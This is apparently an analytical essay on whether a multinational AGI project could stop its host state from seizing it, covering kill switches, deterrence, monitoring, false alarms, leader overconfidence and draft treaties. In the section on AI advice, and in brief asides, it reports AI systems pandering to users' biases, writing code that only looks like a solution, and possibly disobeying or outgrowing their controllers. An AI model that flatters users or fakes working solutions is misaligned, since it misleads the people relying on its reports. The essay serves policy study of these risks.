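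The members also have to respond quickly. Barnett and Scher define a state's breakout time as the time it needs to secretly exceed the permitted level of AI, and they argue that others must detect and answer a breach within that time. If the members of a joint project needed two days to notice a seizure, five to confirm it and a week to agree on a response, they would be too late to stop a host that could make itself safe in ten days.

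States could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. But Barnett and Scher warn that once AI can automate AI research, a state might break out very quickly even with limited computing power. Governments might then have to delete their best systems and return to weaker ones, and it would be hard to verify that they had. Members of a joint project would be reluctant to delete the system they had paid to build.

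### Remaining able to act

The host can weaken the threat by putting data centres underground, spreading them over many sites or building a secret one. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme. A host that expected sabotage might likewise hide its most important work from its partners. Barnett and Scher suggest agreements to prevent this, including a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines, and early tracking of all AI chips.

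Spreading the computers among the members makes it harder for the host to capture them all, but it can also make the project harder to monitor. Partly for that reason, Belfield prefers a cluster in one area, which would also make it more convincing that nobody is secretly training a model. Distributed sites are also less efficient. In one experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was distributed. The multi-sovereign proposal also favours a few large sites, which are easier for members to watch or attack. But if most of those sites were in one country, its government could seize them more easily.

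Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues explains that a state can avert attacks on its AI development by protecting its projects, threatening retaliation, or reassuring rivals so that they see less reason to attack. It might reassure them by leaving its AI industry vulnerable. Mueller thinks this would be difficult for the United States, because the industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies. The members of a new joint project could design it to be vulnerable from the start.

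Mueller also points out that a state cannot maximise both protection and vulnerability. A joint project needs to be safe from outsiders but vulnerable to its own members. Air defences that stop a Chinese missile would also stop an ally's, and a bunker would protect the site from both. Barnett and Scher see a similar problem with computer security under MAIM, which would have to keep terrorists out while letting rival states see and sabotage the work. Kill switches can give members a way to disable the project that outsiders lack, since only members would have the codes. This is a good reason to rely on them rather than on general vulnerability.

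The choice of site creates another conflict. Mueller notes that a state can put valuable assets near civilians so that an attack looks more likely to lead to a wider war. The multi-sovereign proposal puts them far from civilians to make the threat of attack more believable. A host that wanted to escape the threat would have an incentive to build its next data centre near a city.

Most of the founders in Forethought's plan also could not attack the project as a last resort. Britain is the only founder besides the United States with nuclear weapons, and it relies on American missiles to carry them. The multi-sovereign proposal relies heavily on France, which has its own nuclear forces but is not a founder in Forethought's plan.

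The threat may also weaken over time. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage would keep working as states use up methods and their targets improve their defences. Suppose the members of a joint project start with a 60% chance of disabling the AI, and the host's progress reduces that chance by a fifth every three months. The chance falls below the required 22% within fifteen months. Members who foresee this have a reason to act while they still can, like the declining state in Fearon's theory of preventive war.

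The proposal's author expects this to happen slowly. In the author's view, even after AGI arrives, a country such as the United States would need more than three to five years to gain a decisive military advantage, because rivals can maintain a nuclear deterrent more easily than anyone can erode it. That may be right about nuclear forces, but kill switches could fail much sooner, since the host would have both the chips and an advanced AI to study them.

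### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist quoted in Transformer, thinks a state would start a war to stop a rival from building AGI only if it were "almost absolutely certain" that the AGI would ruin it. A government with any doubt might prefer to wait and try to catch up. Mueller likewise thinks China might let the Americans build AGI first, steal what it could, and concentrate on using the technology better.

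Partners that the host had already expelled would have fewer reasons to hold back. Mueller notes that some threats are credible because carrying them out is in the threatener's own interest. If an expelled partner values living under the host's sole control at −10, and disabling the AI and suffering the host's retaliation at −4, it does better to disable the AI. Threatening the partner's data centres in return may not deter it, since it was about to lose most of their value anyway. Mueller compares this to a chess player giving up a rook for the opponent's queen.

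The host could buy the partner off instead. If it offered protection and cheap use of the AI, and this raised the value of submission from −10 to −2, the partner would not use the switch. The favoured group in Weingast's game stands aside for the same reason. The fewer members it takes to stop the AI, the more partners the host has to buy off. In a group of nine, it has to buy off at least six of its eight partners if any three members can stop the AI, but only four if five are needed.

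It is also unclear how precisely the members should state what would make them act. Mueller warns that an exact red line lets an opponent safely go right up to it. American and Russian leaders have also failed to carry out many such threats in the past decade. The multi-sovereign proposal therefore favours ambiguous thresholds, which keep the other side cautious and leave governments free to choose a suitable response. But ambiguity suits a single state better than a group whose members need a clear line to act together, as those in Weingast's game do.

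Critics also worry about escalation. Barnett and Scher note that destroying data centres would go far beyond anything in current US-China relations, and that states have usually sabotaged one another's military projects during wars. They suggest emergency communication channels, threats limited to data centres, and responses that increase gradually in severity. The multi-sovereign proposal also starts with trade restrictions and leaves missile strikes until last. Its author adds that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response.

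Ukraine is an imperfect comparison because it had little peace to lose. It was already defending itself against a full-scale invasion, and Russia has bombed its cities throughout the war. A member that struck the United States would be starting the fighting with the country that had protected it for decades.

Rival states outside the project might unintentionally enforce its rules. Belfield thinks adversaries would fear a joint project less than a purely American one, and Mueller thinks even a group that excluded China might reassure Beijing if the allies seemed able to restrain Washington. Expelling the allies would remove that reassurance and increase the risk of Chinese sabotage, so the host has a reason to keep them. But China would have no interest in restoring the allies' votes, and might prefer to attack before the project succeeded, whoever controlled it.

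### False alarms

Cyberattacks are fairly cheap and hard to trace. Transformer therefore predicts that under MAIM, China would constantly carry out low-level sabotage in case the United States was secretly building superintelligence. These attacks might not slow the American project much, and the fear of war would deter China from the larger attacks that could, so MAIM would offer little protection against a determined bid for dominance. Mueller agrees that retaliatory threats do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay anonymous, but adds that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage.

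Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to MAIM's critics, that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make those threats more stabilising. This is a fair answer to the objection that MAIM would introduce a new danger, but it doesn't show that the threats would stop a state determined to go ahead.

In a joint project, good monitoring could still produce mostly false alarms, because attempted seizures would be rare. Suppose the host attempts a seizure in 1% of years, and monitors detect 90% of attempts but also raise the alarm in 5% of years without one. Only about 15% of alarms would then be genuine. For an alarm to be more likely true than false, the monitors would have to reduce the false-alarm rate below 1%.

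A reversible kill switch makes these mistakes much less damaging. The members could stop the computers for three days, send in inspectors, and restart the AI if they found nothing wrong, whereas they couldn't undo a missile strike. Being able to reverse a mistake is probably the greatest advantage of putting the threat inside an institution, although the host could still cite a false alarm as a reason to take the switches away.

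### Blackmail

A member could also threaten to stop the AI for its own profit. In *Coercive Cooperation*, the engineer Eric Drexler distinguishes pressure that helps states reach an arrangement that benefits them all from pressure that forces concessions. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. A member might use its switch to get its inspectors back into a data centre or to demand a larger share of the profits, and either way it would probably claim to be defending the treaty.

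Small members would be well placed to enforce the rules by disabling the project, because they would lose little from a stoppage. Suppose the project loses 100 for every week the AI is off, and members share the loss in proportion to their equity in Forethought's plan. The United States would then lose 52 a week and a typical founding partner about 2, so the partner could hold out much longer.

A higher threshold prevents one member from doing this alone, but also makes the members less likely to respond to a real seizure. In the table, each of the host's eight partners independently has an assumed 30% chance of using its switch after a seizure. Each of the nine members has an assumed 5% chance each year of trying to use its switch for blackmail or by mistake.

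| Members needed to stop the AI | Chance that enough act after a seizure | Yearly chance of a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| One | 94% | 37% |
| Two | 74% | 7% |
| Three | 45% | 0.8% |
| Five | 6% | Less than 0.01% |

With these numbers, a threshold of three works fairly well. If the kill switches are reliable, the members exceed the required 22% and needless stops are rare. The multi-sovereign proposal's figure of 30% would also mean three of nine members. But real members would not act independently. Several might panic over the same false report, or agree to make a joint demand.

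The charter would have to count members rather than votes, because under Forethought's voting shares the United States could reach a 30% threshold alone, while its eight founding partners could not reach it even together.

Some rules could make blackmail less profitable. Each stop could expire after a few days unless more members joined it, and the charter could cancel any concession the host made while the AI was off. The members that triggered a stop could also be required to pay for the lost time if inspectors found no breach, though a high charge would make them hesitate during a real seizure.

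Repeated demands would also make the host more willing to take over. If they reduced the value of keeping the rules from 8 to 5, the host's break-even chance would fall from 70% to about 63%. The members would then need a 31% chance of disabling the project, instead of 22%, to deter the host.

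## Would a member know that its advantage was large enough to seize the project?

The break-even test assumes that the host knows its chance of success, but a real host would have to guess. A host unsure whether its lead was decisive would have to risk its chip supply, its alliances and perhaps its cities on an estimate that nobody could check. This doubt might therefore deter a seizure that neither law nor military force could prevent. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect considerable uncertainty about the size and duration of any temporary lead in AI, which they think would give the leader less reason to attempt anything dramatic.

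### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Fearon gives the most detailed reasons for such doubt when he discusses a disarming strike on a nuclear-armed state. The strike would happen only once, so the attacker would have no earlier attempts from which to estimate its chance of success. Like the strike, a national air traffic system depends on thousands of parts that can fail, but it runs every day, so engineers can learn from its failures. The attacker could run simulations, but these would rest on a great many assumptions that only the attack itself could test. Fearon thinks AGI might improve the forecasts or might produce highly misleading ones, and that leaders would find it hard to tell which.

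Small errors in such an estimate matter a great deal. Suppose an attack has 500 steps that must all work, and that failures are independent. If each step works 99.99% of the time, the attack has about a 95% chance of success. If each works 99.9% of the time, the chance is about 61%. Engineers would have to try each step thousands of times under realistic conditions to tell 99.99% from 99.9%.

Fearon adds that commanders may trust their own equipment less as AI gets better at breaking into military computers. When a missile fails a test, they may not know whether an engineer made a mistake or an enemy has altered the software. He thinks this could slightly favor peace if both sides were about equally vulnerable.

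The host of a joint project would have at least four separate doubts:

- It may not know how powerful the AI is. According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, nobody can predict exactly what an AGI "wonder-weapon" would look like. An AI that does excellent research might still be unable to produce one.
- It may not know what defences the other members have hidden, such as a second way to shut down the computers or a capable AI system of their own.
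- It cannot be sure whether they would retaliate, since their governments may not know until they have to decide.
- It may not know whether the AI would obey. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the same collection that developers can build ever-smarter systems but cannot yet reliably understand or control them. An AI trained to serve nine governments might refuse orders from one.

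A leader could be confident about every part of the plan and still have poor odds overall. If the host needs favourable answers on all four points, the answers are independent, and it is 90% sure of each, its chance of success is only 66%. In the base case it needs 70%, which would require being about 91.5% sure of each.

But the host may not have to resolve all these doubts before it acts. Fearon is discussing destroying a rival's nuclear forces. Locking foreign engineers out of a data centre is a much smaller operation, and guards can rehearse it. The host could call the lockout a security emergency, keep the AI running, and find out over the following weeks whether its partners could do anything about it. If it could back down without much harm, its break-even chance might be 40% or lower instead of 70%. The difficulty of rehearsing an attack therefore does more to protect a nuclear-armed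 state from being disarmed than to protect Japan's place in the project.

### What a wide range of estimates does

Suppose the host's advisers put the chance of success anywhere between 45% and 95%, with 70% in the middle. If the leader takes the average, an attempt is worth 8, the same as keeping the rules and the same as if every adviser had said 70%. Disagreement among the advisers deters only a leader who dislikes uncertainty.

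A cautious leader might act on the lowest estimate, 45%, which makes an attempt worth −2, so he follows the rules. A bold leader might act on the highest, 95%, which makes an attempt worth 18. The table shows how high the middle estimate must be before each type of leader will try.

| Leader | Estimates within 5 points of the middle | Estimates within 25 points of the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, goes by the lowest | 75% | 95% |
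| Goes by the average | 70% | 70% |
| Bold, goes by the highest | 65% | 45% |

More doubt about whether the advantage is large enough makes a cautious leader safer but a bold one more dangerous. The other members cannot choose who leads the host country, and an election during the project might replace a cautious leader with a bold one, or the reverse.

Doubt may also delay a seizure rather than prevent it. Suppose the true chance of success is equally likely to be 95% or 45%. An attempt today is worth 8 on average, the same as keeping the rules. If the host first finds out which chance is the true one, it can attempt a seizure if it is 95%, for 18, and keep the rules if it is 45%, for 8. That is worth 13 on average, so the host does better to wait, as long as it can learn more and nobody else acts in the meantime. The delay gives the other members more time, but the host uses it to find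 out whether it would win.

### Confidence before wars

Historians and psychologists have found that leaders often feel much less doubt than they should. The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "most nations entered wars with an unjustified degree of optimism". In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the book's 2025 edition, Lehmann cites President Putin's expectations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a classic example. Better information does not always help. In the late 1890s Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, published six volumes predicting that a war between industrial states would be long and murderous, with soldiers hiding in trenches along enormous fronts. Most military experts expected a short war, and governments disregarded Bloch's prediction in 1914.

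Lebow (2025) finds in *Why Nations Still Fight* that, in wars involving rising and great powers since 1648, the states that started the fighting won only about half the time and achieved their political goals in only about a quarter of cases. He also finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of all significant uses of force between states since 1945. He thinks leaders often ignored information they needed and already had, and often did not seriously compare what they stood to lose and gain. A wide range of estimates would not deter such leaders, because they would not ask for an estimate.

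*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) reviews psychological research showing that most people exaggerate their abilities, their control over events and their safety from harm. These biases seem to get worse in groups, organisations and states, so a cabinet or a general staff may not correct an overconfident president.

National security officials show the same tendency. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When the officials thought a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). If a host's advisers made the same error, they would tell their leader that an attempt was worth 16 when it was worth 4, half the value of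 keeping the rules. Friedman also found that two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance. But they were answering survey questions, and such brief training might do little for a leader who badly wants to hear that he will win.

The evidence from past wars covers leaders who chose to fight and mostly leaves out those who considered an attack, doubted that it would work and stayed at home, so it cannot show how often doubt prevents wars. Mueller points out that wars between states are rare and that leaders who go to war tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks. Lebow accepts that leaders sometimes hold back because they overestimate an opponent. Van Evera, in *What Were They Thinking?*, lecture notes on misperception, agrees that errors sometimes prevent wars but thinks they more often raise the risk of war. Doubt probably restrains many governments, but the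 other members have most reason to fear those it doesn't restrain.

Some of the people best placed to judge AI also have reasons to exaggerate its power. Mueller warns a country leading the race not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival, but adds that companies and individuals have strong incentives to oversell it because big claims attract investment. A host's leader would probably get his first estimate of the AI's power from the people who built it.

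### When doubt makes a member act first

A member unsure about its own lead may be just as unsure about everyone else's. In the base case, if fear of the other members cuts the value of keeping the rules from 8 to 2, the break-even chance of success falls from 70% to 55%. A leader who thinks he has a 60% chance would then attempt a seizure he would otherwise have rejected, even though his odds have not improved.

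Fearon sees a similar danger between nuclear states. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, partly because few leaders would think the political gains worth the risk. He considers it more likely that one side would attack during an intense crisis because each feared the other was about to strike.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, goes further in her chapter of the collection and argues that ambiguity is the main danger. She expects it to be worst in the "pre-AGI zone", her term for the period when governments know that AGI may be coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who showed that a state can frighten others by arming to defend itself. If the other states cannot tell defence from preparation for attack, they assume the worst and arm in turn, and may decide that striking early is safer than falling behind. Kreps thinks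 this is harder to avoid with AI than with missiles, which states can count, because much of the progress in AI is in data, private code and computer clusters that outsiders cannot easily inspect.

Her solution is to reach AGI quickly while being fairly open about progress. Governments and companies could publish test results, track computing power, and check one another's claims through hardware audits or patterns of energy use. Brundage objects to the speed, arguing that competition already leads developers to cut corners on safety. His example is outside testing, which typically lasted days or weeks by 2025, whereas in 2023 companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

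Kreps uses the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to show the effects of uncertainty. But the United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war with each other in those years, partly because American planners doubted whether atomic bombing would defeat the Soviet Union. The period therefore also gives some support to the view that doubt about winning discourages attack.

Whether better information discourages seizure depends on what it shows, which makes the two views easier to reconcile. If it showed that no member was far ahead, the members would have less to fear and less to gain from seizure, as Kreps hopes. But a host that learned it had a decisive lead would lose its main reason for caution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* finds something similar in a model of two competing countries, where technological certainty may encourage a confident frontrunner to race.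 Openness is therefore most useful early, while the members are still close together. If a project promised to share its test results, the host could learn from them a year later that it was safe to break the treaty.

### Whether AI advice would remove the doubt

The AI might help its owner judge the odds. Kreps expects AGI to be useful for forecasting. It might, for instance, model a rival's intentions or trace the effects of a blockade. She thinks governments would be less likely to misread one another if they worked from similar forecasts. A joint project could give every member the same forecasts of what would follow a breach. If these showed that a seizure would probably fail, they would reinforce the rules. But the host could also consult the AI in private, and a forecast of success would weaken the rules.

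An AI could probably answer some parts of the question better than others. It could test its own skill at breaking into computers, and spies might tell it about some of the partners' defences. It would have more trouble predicting whether the Dutch cabinet would risk a confrontation. Mueller suspects decisions to go to war will be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because many factors matter and there are few past cases to learn from.

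The greater risk may be that a member feels sure of its advantage without knowing how large it is. Brundage reports that AI systems readily pander to people's biases and sometimes answer programming problems with code that only looks like a solution. A leader who hoped to hear that a seizure would succeed might get a detailed and convincing plan from such a system. Kreps acknowledges that errors could compound if officials trusted a system's output at every stage of a decision. On the other hand, a system that stated its uncertainty honestly could correct advisers who say 90% when they should say 60%, and its estimates might deter a bold leader from an attempt. The outcome would depend largely on how the developers trained the system, and in a seized project they would work for the host.

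### Keeping members uncertain on purpose

If doubt about its advantage keeps a member from seizing a joint project, the project's designers might try to preserve that doubt. They could keep the members from learning how capable the AI was, but this would interfere with safety testing. Testers need to know whether the AI can break into computer networks or help someone build a weapon, and a government could use the same results to judge how useful the AI would be in a war. If the project skipped those tests, it would be running a system whose dangers nobody had measured. If it ran them and restricted the results, the host would probably still find out, because it would manage the project day to day. Its partners would not know the results and would have more reason to assume the worst. Threats to disable the AI also work less well when the partners cannot see how capable it has become, the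 problem named in the title of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

The partners would be safer if they hid the details of their defences but not their existence, because a host that saw no defences might conclude that there were none. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* explains that states have reasons to misrepresent their strength, which can leave both sides too optimistic about a fight. The theory is hard to test because researchers often have to infer after a war how optimistic governments were. Nuclear states deal with the risk of misjudgement by disclosing that they have missile submarines while hiding where they are. The partners could likewise announce that they had independent means of stopping the AI, let a neutral inspector confirm it, and keep the locations secret.

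The project could also use chance, like Geist and Moon's submarine captain with his dice. It might draw lots each morning to decide which partner's technicians inspect which building, so that the host could not plan a seizure around a known schedule. This would not weaken safety testing and might improve it.

The chip-making members could use a more aggressive form of secrecy, with greater drawbacks, by leaving the host unsure whether they had built hidden shut-off devices into the hardware. If the AI then behaved strangely, engineers would not know whether the cause was a fault or sabotage. Thieves might also find any such devices and use them. Opening everything to inspection would remove this doubt, but Vaynman and Volpe warn that thorough inspection of AI can expose the algorithms, training data and military uses that governments most want to protect.

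The host might also suspect that partners who hid shut-offs in the chips were planning a seizure of their own. Suppose the rumour of hidden devices lowered the host's estimated chance of success from 80% to 65%, but this suspicion lowered the value it saw in keeping the rules from 8 to 5. The break-even chance would fall from 70% to 62.5%, so the host would still think a seizure worth attempting.

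## What can be done if no design binds the holder?

If the sceptic is right, a host with a decisive advantage can break any treaty, replace any split key and bypass any kill switch. States could still try to prevent such an advantage, delay it, share it, agree on terms before anyone gains it, or choose who gets it. But each of these options also depends on somebody keeping a promise, so the commitment problem may reappear.

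### Preventing the asset from existing

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone can make it safe, published a draft treaty to stop them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every other country. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored building.

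The treaty would also ban research into training AI with less computing. The amount needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be trained without approval in a little over four years, because it would take fewer than 10²².

Inspectors would monitor the chips, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies would check on each other independently. A party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the project as a last resort, and the other parties would have promised not to retaliate. Surprise inspections would give less protection because they would need a consensus of the Executive Council. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory.

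A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to surrender its large chip clusters or disable them permanently. A great power that wanted to leave might refuse to do either. MIRI's notes mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, a stronger safeguard that the draft omits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes no such switches exist and concludes that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. It recommends only four months' notice, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building a large data centre.

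A ban avoids the worst form of the commitment problem because the parties can still punish one another while nobody has superintelligence. Fear of the technology also makes breaking the ban less attractive. Suppose a government is certain it would win a race and values sole control at 20, as in the break-even test, but believes there is a 10% chance that the AI would kill everyone, an outcome it values at −100. Breaking the ban is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, the same as keeping it.

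But the ban is partly meant to give researchers time to make superintelligence safe. If they reduced the danger from 10% to 2%, breaking the ban would be worth 17.6, so the government's reason to comply would weaken as the research succeeded. A breakout might also be quick, since the treaty lets countries keep their monitored chips. MIRI's researchers acknowledge this and say scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen a breakout to a decade or more.

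The main objection to the ban is that it postpones the problem. MIRI wants the ban to last until superintelligence is safe to build, and suggests that a globally monitored AI project might be one condition for lifting it. The draft warns that an aligned superintelligence might give its developer "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power". The project's members would then have to bind whoever could seize it.

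### Keeping several projects level

States that could not prevent the asset's development might try to ensure that several of them got it at about the same time. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip that could prove what work the chip had done or block forbidden work. Rival states could use such processors to cap the size of one another's models or the computing power used to train them.

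States could also share the leading model. It would run privately on another state's chips, which would keep the weights secret, and its developer could not withdraw it. This comes closest to escaping the commitment problem, because the leader could not easily take back what it had shared. But a leader with more chips could run more copies and use them to find better methods, so Aarne and Petrie also consider capping the total computing power in data centres.

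The main objection is that a close race leaves little time to respond to cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

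A close race can also cause panic near the end. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a country that sees its rival about to succeed, expects to lose everything, and deploys its own unsafe system first. Verification may keep the race calm early on, but later it shows the slower country that it is about to lose. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with a way to share the prize. A promise to share it after the race would depend on the winner's good faith, which is the original problem. Sharing each model during the race would depend less on good faith, because the slower country would already have a working system.

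### Slowing the shift in power

Powell's condition for war implies that a bargain that would fail if power shifted suddenly may hold if power shifts gradually. A slower shift also gives the other parties more time to react to a breach.

Aarne and Petrie ask how much a state would gain by being the first to defect from an agreement between two rival blocs. They set the value of cooperating at 1 and the value of losing a race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Let winning be worth *v*, let *d* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and let *p* be the first defector's chance of winning if it does not. A state does better to keep the agreement when

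*v*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1.

This is the break-even test with no extra penalty for failure and an added risk of catastrophe. The table shows how high the defector's chance of winning can be before defection becomes worthwhile.

| Value of winning (cooperating = 1) | Chance of catastrophe | Defection pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
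| 2.5 | 10% | 44% |

Aarne and Petrie think that the values in the first row are reasonable and that quick detection could keep the defector's chance of winning well below 74%. But in the base case of the break-even test, sole control is worth 20 and keeping the rules is worth 8, a ratio of 2.5. A state with a 50% chance of winning would then defect even without a head start.

Aarne and Petrie also compare two kinds of agreement. Under a verification agreement, the chips report what they are doing but don't block anything. If one side starts a forbidden training run, the other can quickly start its own, so the first defector's chance of winning stays close to 50%. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and changing the rules requires cryptographic signatures from other parties. A state that secretly found a way round these restrictions could race ahead while its rivals'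 chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a verification agreement would probably be more stable, even though a ruleset agreement seems safer.

They reach the opposite conclusion if a defector could gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. In that case, being free to race would not help the others, but locks might delay the defector. Aarne and Petrie consider this unlikely for now, because with nearly continuous verification the defector might have only hours. That is more reassuring about a state that still has to train its AI than about the host of a joint project, which could seize a finished system and give it new orders.

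The locks would also need to be trustworthy. Two rival blocs could each design a security processor, and every chip would carry both and shut down if their outputs differed. Inspectors could also examine a random sample of new chips. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered chips.

Even a pause that everyone obeys can become harder to enforce. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months during the pause. A follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up at the start, but only 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors therefore have to find cheating sooner, which raises the cost of monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to about 32 months. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting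 group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause for five years, which is longer than either limit. A freeze on new chips would stop growth in computing power from shortening the catch-up time, but countries would have to give up the other uses of those chips.

Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on what a successful breakout is worth. Gan values it at 3.2, cooperation at 2.5 and an open race at 1. With these values, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If a successful breakout were worth 2.5 times as much as cooperation, with the other values unchanged, inspectors would need a 71% chance of timely detection, and monitoring would be too expensive from the first day. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the example,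 the original leader still finishes first after it resumes work.

Slowing progress therefore helps members enforce rules while they can still react, but it does nothing to bind a state that eventually gets too far ahead.

### Fixing terms early

States may find it easier to agree on fair terms while none of them knows who will win. Suppose two states have equal chances of winning a race, and winning is worth 20 while losing is worth −20. Each expects 0 from racing, so both would accept an agreement worth 8 to each. But once one state has won, it would give up 12 by keeping the agreement, and the uncertainty that led it to sign no longer gives it a reason to comply.

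Another reason to settle terms early is that the weaker parties still have leverage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes this argument about humans bargaining with AI, and much of it also applies to partners bargaining with a host. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which may be less than it had before. A stronger side that does not care about the weaker one has a reason to leave it as well off as before only while the weaker side can withhold something valuable or do enough damage.

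Suppose a host's partners need 20% of the available resources to be as well off as before. If losing their supplies would cost the host 15% of its output, and a conflict would cost it another 10%, the partners' leverage is 25%, which is enough. If the host's output then grows tenfold while the damage they can do in a conflict stays the same, the 10% falls to 1% and their leverage falls to 16%. A selfish host then has no reason to leave them the 20% they need.

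Partners that expect no design to bind the holder may halt the project while they still can, as in Fearon's model of preventive war. Mohseni concludes that a device that holds the stronger side to future terms is most likely to work if the parties build it while the weaker side still has leverage. A device built later would reflect the stronger side's greater bargaining power.

A supplier's leverage also depends on who else can supply the same thing. If the host can buy an input from several similar suppliers, those suppliers undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Chip-making members that could replace one another would therefore need to agree among themselves before bargaining with the host.

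Aarne and Petrie similarly expect countries that are falling behind to bargain while they still have military and economic leverage. The leader would rather promise not to threaten the others, for example by agreeing not to develop defences that would make their nuclear weapons useless. But nobody can list every dangerous technology in advance, and by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the others might be too weak to demand a new promise.

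The main objection to setting terms early is that they still have to bind the winner later. Mohseni warns that a commitment device may have to restrain a party that can outthink whoever enforces it. Once the weaker side has lost its leverage, the law would depend on another AI to enforce it or on a constraint inside the first AI, so "binding institutions move the alignment question to the enforcer". Hobbes made the same objection to proposals to limit a sovereign.

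Early agreement is therefore most useful for arranging things that would be hard to undo, such as factories abroad, split keys and chips with locks. States that arranged them before anyone had the asset would also avoid the transition problem that the planners of 1946 faced. But if the sceptic is right that the holder could eventually get round all of them, they would only delay the holder.

### Choosing the holder

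If a holder with a decisive advantage can do whatever it wants, its aims matter a great deal. MacAskill and Hadshar would choose a coalition of democracies as the holder. MIRI warns in a draft that under present conditions a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving control with perhaps one to ten people. A coalition might abuse its power, but it could still be a better choice than so small a group.

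One option is to rely on a holder that is unwilling to abuse its power, which requires no enforcer. This avoids the commitment problem only if the holder stays unwilling. If each new government had a 5% chance of being one that would abuse a decisive advantage, the chance of at least one such government in ten successive ones would be about 40%. One might be enough for this option to fail, because it could use the advantage to stay in power. Requiring several democracies to agree would lower the risk, but only while none of them could act alone.

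A country that treats its own citizens well may treat outsiders badly. The United States held regular elections while it took the Black Hills from the Lakota Sioux. A coalition of democracies might share power fairly among its members and still give very little to everyone else.

The holder's character might also change through competition inside the coalition. Mohseni models AI systems that grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and finds that selfish ones spread unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the share that generous ones give away. Political factions may behave similarly. Suppose generous factions give 20% of their resources to outsiders and selfish factions give nothing. If monitors catch 80% of selfish factions and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, the expected penalty is 24%. This is more than the 20% that generous factions give away, so selfish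 factions would not spread.

But if the monitors come from the same factions and the selfish ones protect each other, the expected penalty falls as the selfish factions' share grows. Once that share exceeds a sixth, the expected penalty drops below 20% and the selfish factions take over. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the group they watch. If a coalition had a decisive advantage, those monitors would come from countries it had already overpowered. They could report an abuse but could not impose the penalty.
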